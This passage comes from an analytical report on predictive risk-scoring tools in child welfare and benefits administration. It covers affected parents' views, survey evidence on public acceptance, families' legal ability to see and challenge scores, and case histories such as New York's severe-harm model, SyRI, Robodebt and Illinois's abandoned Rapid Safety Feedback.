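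In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they heard a threat in the statement that similar mothers had a 1 in 5 chance of losing a child to foster care, and they wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An agency that responded by offering the visit without mentioning the statistic would give a mother good reason to feel deceived if she later learned that a model had selected her.

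Brown's team had worked with an agency and asked about particular design choices. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked independently and asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, each starting with a short explanation of the models. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Fourteen said they were parents affected by the system, 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work, and some were both.

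Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about predictive tools, 19 disagreed that the tools would improve outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust the agencies themselves to make unbiased decisions, and only one did.

In an appendix, the researchers report that 19 participants moved from neutral to disagreement between the surveys before and after the workshop. If so, all 19 who ended up opposed had started out neutral, even though the researchers say the workshops barely changed people's views. Later groups could also read earlier groups' comments. Recruitment probably favored critics, since 13 people came through an organization for affected parents that also trains parent advocates. The study is good evidence of what informed critics object to, but not of how many parents agree with them.

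### How distrust of an agency reaches its tool

Participants in these workshops interpreted the agency's records differently from how a model uses them. A model may treat six earlier cases as a sign of risk. The director of one private agency, who had grown up in foster care, saw them as six times the system had failed to help the family. Participants also doubted that a score would remove workers' bias, because workers enter some of the data and can override the result. One mother expected to have to fight a computer system as well as the agency. Workers expected to be blamed more if a child died after they had disagreed with a high score.

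Parents' experience of investigations explains some of this distrust. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents in New York City. The city uses its models after the hotline stage, to decide how closely to monitor families under investigation and whether other families are ready to leave preventive services. Only two of the parents knew about the models.

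Three months after giving birth, a mother whom Washington calls Kassy went to the police to report that her child's father had assaulted her. An officer reported her to the child abuse hotline. Caseworkers came to her home that night and told her to undress the baby. The agency did not confirm any maltreatment but still referred her to preventive services. She signed a medical release without reading it closely because she wanted the workers to leave. The city's models use more than 260 data points, which can include this kind of health information. Kassy's complaint is about what happened when she asked for help, so a more accurate model would not address it. We can't tell from thirteen interviews how common such experiences are, but we can see how a parent could come to regard a risk score as one more intrusion.

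Edwards, Gillies and Gorin (2021), in *Data linkage for early intervention in the UK*, surveyed 843 parents in Britain about linking public records to identify families for early help. More than 80 percent accepted this for purposes such as preventing child abuse, but only about half trusted particular services, such as children's social work teams, to do it. Sixty percent said parents should have to give permission.

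Black parents were more skeptical. Sixty-two percent said that using families' records this way might discourage them from seeking services. Black parents seem to have made up about 5 percent of the sample, or some 40 people, so the margin of error is around 15 percentage points. Even so, an official who relied only on the 80 percent figure would badly misjudge how these parents feel about the services that would hold their data.

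People who distrust a public service may still accept its software. In 2025 Nesta, a British innovation charity, held 36 workshops on two government AI tools with 281 members of the public and social care users. One tool, Magic Notes, transcribes and summarizes social workers' meetings. Only 13 percent of participants were satisfied with social care, but 74 percent thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks after learning about its safeguards, according to Social Enterprise UK. They strongly expected social workers to check and approve every summary. Magic Notes most likely got a warmer response than risk scores because it reduces paperwork, while a risk score singles out a family. The participants also differed, since Nesta did not recruit mainly people whom an agency had investigated.

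### Three views of scoring

Virginia Eubanks, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts and many lawyers who defend parents see scoring as an extension of the surveillance of poor and Black families. Eubanks argues that data systems can deepen the inequalities they record. Roberts wants researchers to measure the damage the child welfare system does to communities, and would give Black families control of it. The ACLU auditors explain that some critics call child welfare the "family regulation system" because they believe it responds to poverty with punishment instead of support. In the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), the Pittsburgh lawyer Robin Frank recalls clients asking whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance, a question Frank could not answer.

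Some county officials accept part of this criticism. Bruce Noel, who oversees Allegheny's screeners, told the Associated Press that people who rely on public services will get higher scores than White middle-class people who have less contact with those services. The county was considering adding private insurance data to learn more about better-off families. That might make the records less lopsided, but the county would be watching more people, which is the opposite of what Roberts wants.

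Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, says workers make around 15,000 screening decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information." In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Dalton says that gut feeling is not good enough. Dalton acknowledges that the county's data are biased but says the tools lead to less biased decisions than intuition or checklists do. On this view, families are judged whether or not the county uses the information it already holds, and refusing to use it leaves a child's safety to chance and to the biases of whoever takes the call. The Colorado trial's results on injuries give this argument some support, but the evidence that scores reduce bias is weaker.

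Participants in workshops held by Stapleton and colleagues suggested using the screening models' data to evaluate agencies, caseworkers, foster homes and the people who report families. They also proposed a tool to advise teachers and others who must report suspected abuse or neglect on whether to call the hotline or send a family elsewhere for help. Many would accept a model that directed childcare or housing support to families, but some feared that any help connected to the agency would lead to more reports. When one administrator suggested the label "high need" instead of "high risk," other participants said they would be uncomfortable with any label.

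Other researchers propose ways to give families a say in the models. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, let people explore a model's data and predictions on a screen while an interviewer asks what seems fair to them. Edwards, Gillies and Gorin would let parents see their data online and have errors corrected, and would have independent reviewers check the models. These practical improvements come after an agency has decided to build a model. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use predictive risk models at all. Some of their participants disagreed. One official thought that models with the right data could help while slower reforms went ahead, and two participants wanted to abolish the child welfare system but keep the tools.

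Much of the dispute between Dalton and Roberts is about what an investigation does to a family. If it usually brings help, missing a family in trouble is the worse mistake, but if it usually brings fear and the threat of removal, a tool that finds more families does more harm. Researchers could settle this by comparing similar families with and without an investigation, but not by testing the tool's accuracy. They would need to follow the parents as well as the children and check whether the families still went to doctors and other services.

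### Which safeguards make people more comfortable

The best recent surveys concern welfare benefits, not child protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint project with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Fifty-nine percent were concerned about using AI to assess benefit eligibility, up from 44 percent two years earlier. Only 18 percent had heard of this use. Common worries across all the AI uses surveyed included errors, a lack of transparency and too much reliance on technology over professional judgment.

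Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) had people respond to specific trade-offs rather than asking about safeguards directly, in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. In two of their experiments, participants considered imaginary AI programs that decided benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more claims. They rated the programs on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In a third experiment, participants chose between two AI programs.

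| Feature | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulation | Asked UK residents what would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% said this would |
| A way to appeal | Same survey | 65% said this would |
| Information on how AI made a decision | Same survey | 61% said this would |
| A way to appeal | Told some participants in a UK experiment that claimants could seek redress | No significant change |
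| A human decision-maker | Offered an AI with the same speed and accuracy as public servants | Average answer of 45, slightly favoring humans |
| Accuracy | Had Americans choose between two AI programs | Each extra point of error cut the chance of choosing a program by 1.1 points |
| Speed | Same choices | Each extra point of speed raised it by 0.2 points |

The two results on appeals seem to conflict. When asked directly, most people say an appeal would reassure them, perhaps because it is hard to say otherwise. In the experiment, participants believed that claimants could appeal but were no more willing to let the AI decide. Perhaps they doubted that an appeal would work, or thought it a poor remedy for someone who needs money now. An agency shouldn't expect promising an appeal to make people accept a tool that makes more mistakes. Participants also linked errors to lower trust in the government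 more strongly than they linked speed to higher trust.

Benefit claimants were about 6 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, in both the American and the British experiments. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 points in Britain, even though participants there earned extra money for accurate guesses. When choosing between two AI programs, though, non-claimants penalized the highest error rates more than claimants did. Claimants' greater reluctance may therefore have more to do with AI making the decision than with its mistakes.

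These answers may also be out of date. An earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), reports that the first two experiments ran in February and September 2022, before chatbots made AI familiar to most people. Familiarity has not brought general confidence in government use of AI. In a November 2025 Nesta poll of 2,050 UK adults, 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly.

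### Acceptance and reasons to accept

High public approval alone does not make a tool legitimate. In an essay in the newsletter *Weekly Wonk* (Laris, 2026), Jill Duerr Berrick argues that child welfare agencies' authority depends on public confidence as well as law. People need to believe that interventions are justified, that decisions are fair and that agencies can protect children. But they can be wrong about any of these. A reassuring leaflet could raise an agency's approval without reducing the model's errors. And when only 18 percent of people have heard of a use of AI, a lack of protest does not show that the public consents to it.

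An average can also hide the views of the people a decision affects most. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, and their answer differed from non-claimants' by 6 points, so the overall average was about 1 point from the non-claimants' answer and almost 5 points from the claimants'. A government that followed the average would mostly follow people who would never face the decision. *The moral, the political and social licence in digitally-driven family policy* (Edwards, Gillies and colleagues, 2023) criticizes governments for seeking "social licence," meaning broad public approval, to justify predictive analytics in family policy.

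Opposition from the people affected does not prove that a tool is wrong. A parent might reject a score that would have spared the family an investigation, and a child in danger may have interests that the parent does not share. To have reason to accept a tool, parents need evidence that it improves decisions for families like theirs and a way to correct mistakes about their own. An agency can use a survey to find out whether parents believe they have these things, but it still has to provide them.

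### The people nobody asked

Children have the most at stake, but this research includes almost none of their views. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and recruited only one former foster youth and one adoptee. According to the Associated Press, Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster child who became a therapist and worked in Allegheny's system, thought that even a perfect tool would fail because the data systems behind it were so flawed. A young adult whom the agency left in a dangerous home as a child might disagree. Researchers could interview both former foster children and people who were left in such homes once they are adults.

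Families whose referrals the agency closed are also missing. They may have gained the most from a low score, but some may never learn that anyone reported them. A researcher's letter could reveal the report and cause the distress that closing the case had avoided. Even flagged families are hard to find. The Associated Press could not identify any in Allegheny because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed.

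People who avoid services because they fear ending up in a file are even harder to reach, since recruiting through agencies and parents' groups will miss most of them. Dalton opposes giving parents their scores partly because it might discourage them from seeking help. But the Black parents in the British survey worried about the use of the records themselves, so keeping scores secret would not remove that fear. A county could look for signs of avoidance by surveying a random sample of parents, recruited outside its own services, about whether they had ever put off seeing a doctor or seeking help because of what someone might write down.

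## Legal records: whether a family can see and challenge a score

A parent who doesn't know that a risk score exists can't correct a mistake in it. The county was slow to find a software fault that gave the AFST false histories for some families, and it later told the Associated Press that wrong scores had sometimes appeared for more than two years. A parent shown their history could have seen the error at once, though one whose score was too low would have had little reason to report it.

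A working right to challenge a decision has five parts:

- Somebody tells the family that the agency has made a decision about them and that a model played a part in it.
- The family can see the score, the records behind it and the agency's reasons for acting on it.
- The family can have a wrong record corrected and the score recalculated.
- Someone who did not make the decision, but has the power to change it, hears the complaint.
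- The answer comes soon enough to prevent the harm or undo it.

Even a fair judge can't help parents who don't know there is anything to appeal. Parents also need an explanation in time to use it, since even a full one helps little if it arrives a year after a court has removed their child.

### Why screening is hard to appeal

Most legal systems let people appeal decisions that settle a matter, such as ending a benefit or removing a child. Opening an investigation does not formally decide anything, so the law usually treats it as a preliminary step and leaves it to the agency. In the United States, the Constitution generally entitles parents to notice and a hearing when the state takes their child, but not when an official decides to investigate a report about them.

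Rights that begin only after a confirmed finding of maltreatment don't help most families. A New York parent can ask the state to change or seal such a finding, but agencies confirmed only 22.6 percent of the 60,571 reports about New York City families in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *Watching the Numbers 2025* (2025). In the other 47,000 or so, parents had no finding to appeal, and any complaint they had was about the investigation itself.

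Allegheny officials defend the tool partly on the grounds that any court case involves lawyers and a judge. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that the hotline decision matters most, because the chance of removal rises once an investigator is involved. In court, the argument is about what the investigator found in the home, so showing that the score behind the visit was wrong is unlikely to change the result.

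Letting parents contest an investigation in advance would give a violent parent time to hide evidence or frighten a child into silence. That danger is much smaller once the investigation is over, and a county could then send the family its score and the records used to calculate it.

### What counties tell families

Allegheny County does not give scores to families or their lawyers. Robin Frank, the Pittsburgh family lawyer, recalled a judge who demanded to know a family's score. The county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Bruce Noel, who oversees the county's screeners, told the Associated Press he was torn about sharing scores because the tool is so complex.

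The digital rights group EFF argues that the county's resistance suggests the scores are too unreliable to show a judge but good enough to target families. But information can help an investigator decide where to look and still be unfair to put before a judge. That does not justify keeping the score from the family's lawyer.

Larimer County, Colorado, took the opposite view when it was testing a similar tool in 2022. Thad Paul, a manager there, called it "unethical not to share the score with families," and the county planned to share scores if it adopted the tool. It has since done so, according to Safe and Stable Futures, which promotes predictive tools. The group's handout doesn't mention sharing scores, and it is unclear whether Larimer families now receive them. Douglas County, south of Denver, said it would share scores with families who asked, which helps only those who know they can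 ask.

A score alone also gives a family little basis for challenging it. In the unnamed Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, the list of possible variables is public, but the county and the designers agreed to keep secret which ones the final model uses. Workers got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

The researchers had planned to test explanations. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, some teams would have seen the factors behind each score and could have changed a family's details to see how the score moved. The researchers dropped this part at the partner organization's request because of feasibility concerns. A parent looking for a mistake would need much the same display. Allegheny gave the ACLU's auditors its model's weights, but a parent would also need the family's data to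 recalculate a score.

### New York's severe-harm model

In New York City, even the caseworkers investigating a family do not know whether a model has flagged it. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used the model, called the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol, since May 2018. On about the tenth day of each investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. Each case gets the score of its highest-scoring child, as in Allegheny.

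ACS carries out about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them an extra review, so it chooses the ones with the highest scores. These details come from the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), a yearly list that city law requires.

Much more came out in 2025, after a news organization obtained ACS's internal technical audit through a public records request. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* reported that the model used 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables included the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of calls ACS had received about a child. The news site Defector, in an article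 sharply critical of ACS, adds that another variable is whether a parent was abused as a child.

The audit concluded that the model was better at identifying past cases that ended in harm than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child being under one year old. But severe harm is so rare that the model's predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct."

The model has no variable for race, but the audit described some of its other variables, such as geography, as possible "partial proxies" for race. The audit also found that the training data probably contained "at least some implicit and systemic biases," because ACS investigates some families at disproportionate rates. Defector quotes a further finding of "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups," which ACS attributes partly to real differences between the groups and partly to bias. The quoted passages give no figures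 for the size of this variation. According to The Markup, New Yorkers report Black families at seven times the rate they report White families, and Black families are 13 times as likely to have a child removed.

ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that nothing in the case files her office receives "suggests or implies" the use of such tools. Several lawyers, advocates and parents learned of the model only when the reporters called.

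One of the parents, Karlena Hamblin, grew up in foster care, sought psychiatric treatment after her son's birth and lost him to foster care in 2017. When she was three months pregnant with her next child, ACS was discussing whether to remove the baby. Her history includes several factors the model considers, but she will probably never learn whether it flagged her daughter's case. Another parent, Jasmine Mitchell, went through two investigations that ACS closed as unfounded. She blames the calls that led to them on an ex-boyfriend and a business partner. She has no way to find out whether the model counts those calls against her, or to have them left out.

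### What the city's yearly list leaves out

The list is more useful than its critics suggest, but a parent could easily misunderstand it. The 2025 edition says that ACS trained the severe-harm model on investigations from April 2014 to April 2016, dates that differ from those in The Markup's article. The next edition, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), says that ACS has since retrained the model on about 815,000 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022. Complaints that the model relies only on cases from 2013 and 2014 are therefore out of date.

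Both editions describe the model's inputs as ACS's own records of a family's involvement with child welfare, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. Neither mentions neighborhoods, mothers' ages or mental health. The description may still be accurate, because ACS's files could include all of these and the retrained model may use different variables. But a parent who read it would not think to check whether ACS had the right diagnosis on file.

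The retraining may also have created a feedback loop. The new training data include more than four years when the old model was selecting cases for review. If those reviews led investigators to confirm more allegations, or prevented later abuse, the new model was trained partly on the old one's effects. Only about 6 percent of investigations are reviewed each year, but they involve the families with the highest scores, for whom the model's accuracy matters most.

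The new test is also weaker in one respect. ACS tested the earlier version of the model on investigations that came after the training period, but it tested the new version on cases from the same years as the training data. Testing on the same years is less likely to reveal whether the model will work on future cases.

ACS reported four tools for 2024 and six for 2025:

| Tool | First used | What it predicts | How ACS uses it |
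|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol | May 2018 | Confirmed physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Chooses investigations for extra review |
| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | A new confirmed investigation within 24 months | Groups service providers by their families' risk, for fairer comparison |
| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | An application for homeless shelter within 12 months | Helps decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers |
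| Caseloads Projection | July 2024 | Caseloads over the next 12 months | Assigns staff to boroughs |
| Service Utilization Model | January 2025 | A new confirmed investigation after services end | Finds low-risk families who have been in services a long time |
| Family Team Conference Model | February 2025 | A new confirmed investigation within 24 months | Sends specialists to some families' planning meetings |

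Defector exaggerates when it calls ACS's tools a "six algorithm suite of surveillance," since one forecasts workloads and another compares service providers. The newest tool raises more concern about whether families can challenge a score. It scores families about 100 days after they start receiving preventive services, before they meet with ACS to discuss their progress. ACS says these meetings should let families take part in discussions "informed by clear, evidence-based information," but its description does not mention telling them that a specialist may be attending because of a score.

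### The agency's defense

ACS argues that its algorithms don't need public oversight because they only select cases for staff to review, and staff make every decision about a family. Marisa Kaufman, an ACS spokesperson, told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias. Kaufman said the agency uses a mix of current and past data and checks whether the model performs similarly for different racial groups. ACS also needs some way to choose the 3,000 cases that get a review, and the old criteria did worse.

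According to the city's list, reviewers look for gaps in routine documentation and practice, and closing those gaps could protect a parent as well as a child. Hiding the score from the investigator also prevents it from prejudicing the investigation. This matters because placements of the highest-risk children rose when supervisors in Northampton saw scores. But hiding the score also keeps it out of the case file, where a parent's lawyer would look for it. ACS could keep a separate record of flagged cases and give the lawyer the relevant entry when the investigation ends.

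The argument that a review matters too little to need oversight is harder to accept, because a senior specialist can tell investigators to interview relatives, contact people who know the family or consult ACS's lawyers, steps they might otherwise have skipped. ACS has not studied whether these reviews change the outcome of a case, including whether a child is removed. Kaufman said an experiment was not feasible, but ACS's limited capacity for reviews makes one easier than usual. ACS could take the 6,000 highest-scoring investigations in a year, randomly choose half for review, and compare what happened to the children in the two groups.

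### SyRI, the Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt

A Dutch court has considered the argument that flagging someone is not a decision about them. The Netherlands' System Risk Indication, or SyRI, could link 17 categories of government data, including taxes, benefits and housing, to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A flag meant only that someone was worth investigating. The state did not notify the people it flagged, although they could ask whether a report on them existed. The state also kept the model secret so that people could not learn how to evade detection.

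Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and did not decide whether a flag was an automated decision under data protection law. But they held that a flag significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed. Because the state had disclosed neither the model nor its risk indicators, the court could not check whether the system discriminated against residents of the poor neighborhoods where the government had used it.

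The court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The ruling ended the system but did not compensate anyone the system had flagged. It also did not prohibit other fraud models, including one that Amsterdam later built.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents could appeal but got no help for years. The tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a learned risk model to choose applications for manual checks, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials doing these checks were not told why an application had received a high score.

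The model selected parents for checks, but officials and the law caused most of the harm. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a parent who had failed to pay or document a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

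The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents who lived outside their homes under child protection orders between 2015 and 2020. Its later comparison with similar families found no evidence that the scandal had caused these placements, but if it did contribute to any of them, compensation came too late to prevent them.

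Australia's Robodebt scheme, which started in 2015, used a fixed formula rather than a learned model. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 two-week periods and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The formula would assume an income of A$1,000 in every period, including those without work, and could produce a debt the person did not owe. The government left the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

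Some people did challenge their debts successfully. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began ruling that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these decisions or apply them to other people's debts. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

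The government had demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It began refunding the money in 2020, settled a class action for A$112 million, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In 2023, a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules.

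| | SyRI | Childcare benefits | Robodebt | New York's severe-harm model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only if the person asked | Of the repayment demand, not the model | Of the supposed debt | None |
| Access to grounds | Model and indicators secret | Some files mostly blacked out | Letters did not make the method clear | General description of the tool |
| Neutral reviewer | Court reviewed the law, not each flag | Courts, which backed the agency until 2019 | Tribunal, which ruled against averaging from 2017 | None for a flag |
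| Remedy | End of the system | Compensation | Refunds and compensation | None |

People in Australia's Robodebt scheme came closest to having everything they needed to challenge a decision, but a successful appeal corrected only that person's debt. Similarly, if a parent proved that a county's software was reading the wrong records, that parent's score might change while other families' scores stayed wrong. The agency would need to be required to check other cases for the same mistake and publish what it found.

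### When a score counts as a decision

Agencies often say that their models only inform decisions. The European Union's highest court limited that defense in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit rating company. After a bank refused a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company gave her the score and a general description of its method but called the details a trade secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision.

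European data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another organization "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency that produced the score, SCHUFA, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank would be unable to.

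Such a score is lawful only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law that provides safeguards allows it. With consent or a contract, the person must at least be able to get a human to step in, express a view and contest the decision. In a 2025 ruling on an Austrian credit check, the same court added that the person has a right to an explanation they can understand of how the company used their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

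These rulings don't apply in Pittsburgh or New York, but they suggest a useful test, because researchers can measure how strongly staff rely on a score. In the Colorado trial, scores did not change the investigation rate even for children at high risk, so a court would probably not treat them as decisions. Allegheny's high-risk rule is a closer case. Supervisors overrode it far more often than German banks seem to have ignored a poor score, but it still made investigations of high-scoring families more common.

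An agency would also benefit under the test from showing that its staff often disagree with the model, even if their disagreements were mistaken. The test would also be hard to apply in New York. Nobody there sees the scores, so the model's ranking determines which cases are reviewed without any human judgment, but lawyers could argue about whether a review affects a family enough to count.

### What current law requires

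The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on listed "high-risk" uses, including systems that help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. The list does not name child protection screening. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate a family rather than whether to grant it a service, so even a European child protection agency could argue that the duties don't apply to its hotline.

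Where the Act's duties apply, a public authority must assess the system's likely effect on people's rights, assign trained staff to oversee it, and tell people that it helps make decisions about them. A person seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The Act does not create an appeal, so the person has to use whatever national law offers. The duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

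In the United States, the closest equivalent is an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who oversee them, and offer those affected human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They had a year to comply.

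Allegheny's high-risk default might meet that definition, but the memorandum covers the federal government's own use of AI, not a county hotline's. The federal government could extend these rules to states through its grants, but it did not do so in the 2026 child welfare grants.

That leaves American families with general protections, such as the Constitution and disability law, and whatever their state or city adds. The public can learn from New York's yearly list that a model exists, but a family can't learn from it whether ACS has used the model on them. In 2023 the state comptroller found that the city had no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI, Vice reported. Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez has proposed outside teams to oversee automated tools. The Digital Fairness Act, a state bill that the New York Civil Liberties Union supports, would require a civil rights audit before an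 agency used such a tool. It would also give people notice and a right to contest the decision.

Under that bill, Hamblin could find out whether a model had been used in her daughter's case. An appeal might come too late to stop the extra review, so the most useful remedy might be having her records corrected before ACS calculates the next score.

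## Case histories: why some agencies kept their tools and others dropped them

Correcting one family's record leaves the model in place for everyone else. Only the agency, or someone with power over it, can stop using the model, and governments in several countries have done so. They often give little explanation, and news reports tend to name only one of several causes. The table compares seven abandoned or shelved tools with the one Allegheny kept.

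| Place and outcome | Who built the tool | What the public could see beforehand | What led up to the decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, newborn study stopped by 2015 | University team working with a ministry | Research paper and government plans | A new minister's objection | Multi-agency teams, and tests on old intake records |
| Illinois, ended 2017 | A nonprofit and its for-profit partner | Little about the model | Extreme scores, missed deaths, a no-bid contract | Plans to link and keep more records |
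| Hackney, ended 2019 | A private company | Little about the model | Poor data and no clear benefit | Social work without the alerts |
| Gladsaxe, stopped 2019 | The municipality | The plan, through the press | Refusal of permission and press criticism | Other Danish research on risk models |
| Oregon, ended 2022 | The state's own researchers | A methods report, a year after launch | A new screening process, and press reports on Allegheny | A structured manual tool |
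| Amsterdam, ended 2023 | The city | Plans, consultations and bias tests | Disappointing results in a live pilot | Caseworkers' judgment, as before |
| Japan, shelved 2025 | A national agency | The plan to build it | Failure on 100 old cases | Staff judgment, as before |
| Allegheny, kept since 2016 | University researchers under contract | Plans and an ethical review, with a methods report in 2017 | No decision to stop | Several new versions |

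### New Zealand's study of newborns

New Zealand planned to score babies at birth, including babies in families nobody had ever reported. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022) trace the plan in *Governing by Algorithm?* through interviews with the minister who stopped it and the official who ran the ministry. Vaithianathan's team had built a model from the records of families on welfare benefits. They started with 224 variables, kept 132, and tested the model on 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006. About one in eight of these children had a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age five. The model's AUC was 0.76, the same figure Allegheny later published for the first version of its tool.

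In November 2014 officials sent the new social development minister, Anne Tolley, a plan for testing the model. They would score every child born in 2015, about 60,000 according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), and wait two years to see which of them had a record of maltreatment. Tolley took this to mean that officials would withhold help from babies they knew to be in danger. She wrote "These are children, not lab rats" on the briefing, ordered the work to stop, and had the document released with her notes on it.

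Tolley had misread the plan. Child protection workers and police would have responded to every report as usual, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*. Tim Dare, who reviewed the ethics of this model before he reviewed Allegheny's, said the same publicly. The study would have been an unusually clean test of the model because the scores could not have affected how anyone treated a family.

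But part of the objection holds even without the misreading. Officials who have a warning about a particular baby and ignore it for two years have made a choice, even if ordinary services carry on. The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, thought no ethics committee would accept it. The ministry could have avoided the problem by saving each baby's records at birth and calculating the scores only after the two years, so that nobody would have had a warning to ignore.

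The ministry had begun to scale back its plans for the model before Tolley wrote the note that accounts of this case usually credit with ending it. In April 2015, three months before the uproar, it announced that it would test predictive modeling only on children who had been reported to it. AUT's *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* treats that announcement as a "no" to scoring newborns. A statistician, Nevil Pierse, had also told the ministry to stop the whole study. McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reports that he was one of two academics the ministry had commissioned to give an ethics committee opposing views.

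After the minister ended one study and one proposed use of risk scores, officials went on exploring another use. The ministry ran a trial on intake decisions in 2016, and Oranga Tamariki's *Enhancing intake decision-making for social workers* (2018) made the results public.

Some of the problems would have remained even if the model had been perfectly accurate. Tolley asked what officials would say when they knocked on the door of a family the model had picked out. Brendan Boyle, who ran the ministry, told Bukowitz and O’Loughlin that social workers were hard to engage when his team talked about a "background risk indicator" but more receptive when it talked about sharing out scarce help. It was also unclear whether the ministry could afford to help all the families the model would find.

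### Illinois and Hackney, which bought from vendors

Illinois hired Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, and its partner Mindshare Technology to run Rapid Safety Feedback. The software scored each child named in an abuse report from 1 to 100, and the agency's screens showed the score as the child's probability of death or serious injury within two years. According to a Chicago Tribune count quoted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), the software gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, and 369 a probability of 100 percent.

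If the scores had been true probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have been expected to die or suffer serious injury within two years. Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed only how closely a child's case matched past cases of severe harm, and that the wording on the screen was confusing. It added that the 4,100 were less than 3 percent of the cases it had analyzed. That is a reasonable share to flag for a second look, but a caseworker who reads that a child is certain to be killed or badly hurt can't treat the number as a ranking. Caseworkers also said the alerts overwhelmed them.

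The tool also gave no high-risk rating to some children who later died. One was Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old whose family the agency had investigated at least ten times. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the Tribune found many data entry errors in two of the missed cases, and that the software often failed to connect a child's file with investigations of siblings or other adults in the home. Eckerd blamed the errors in the agency's data. The agency's director, Beverly Walker, said the tool was not "predicting any of the bad cases" and ended the $366,000 program in December 2017.

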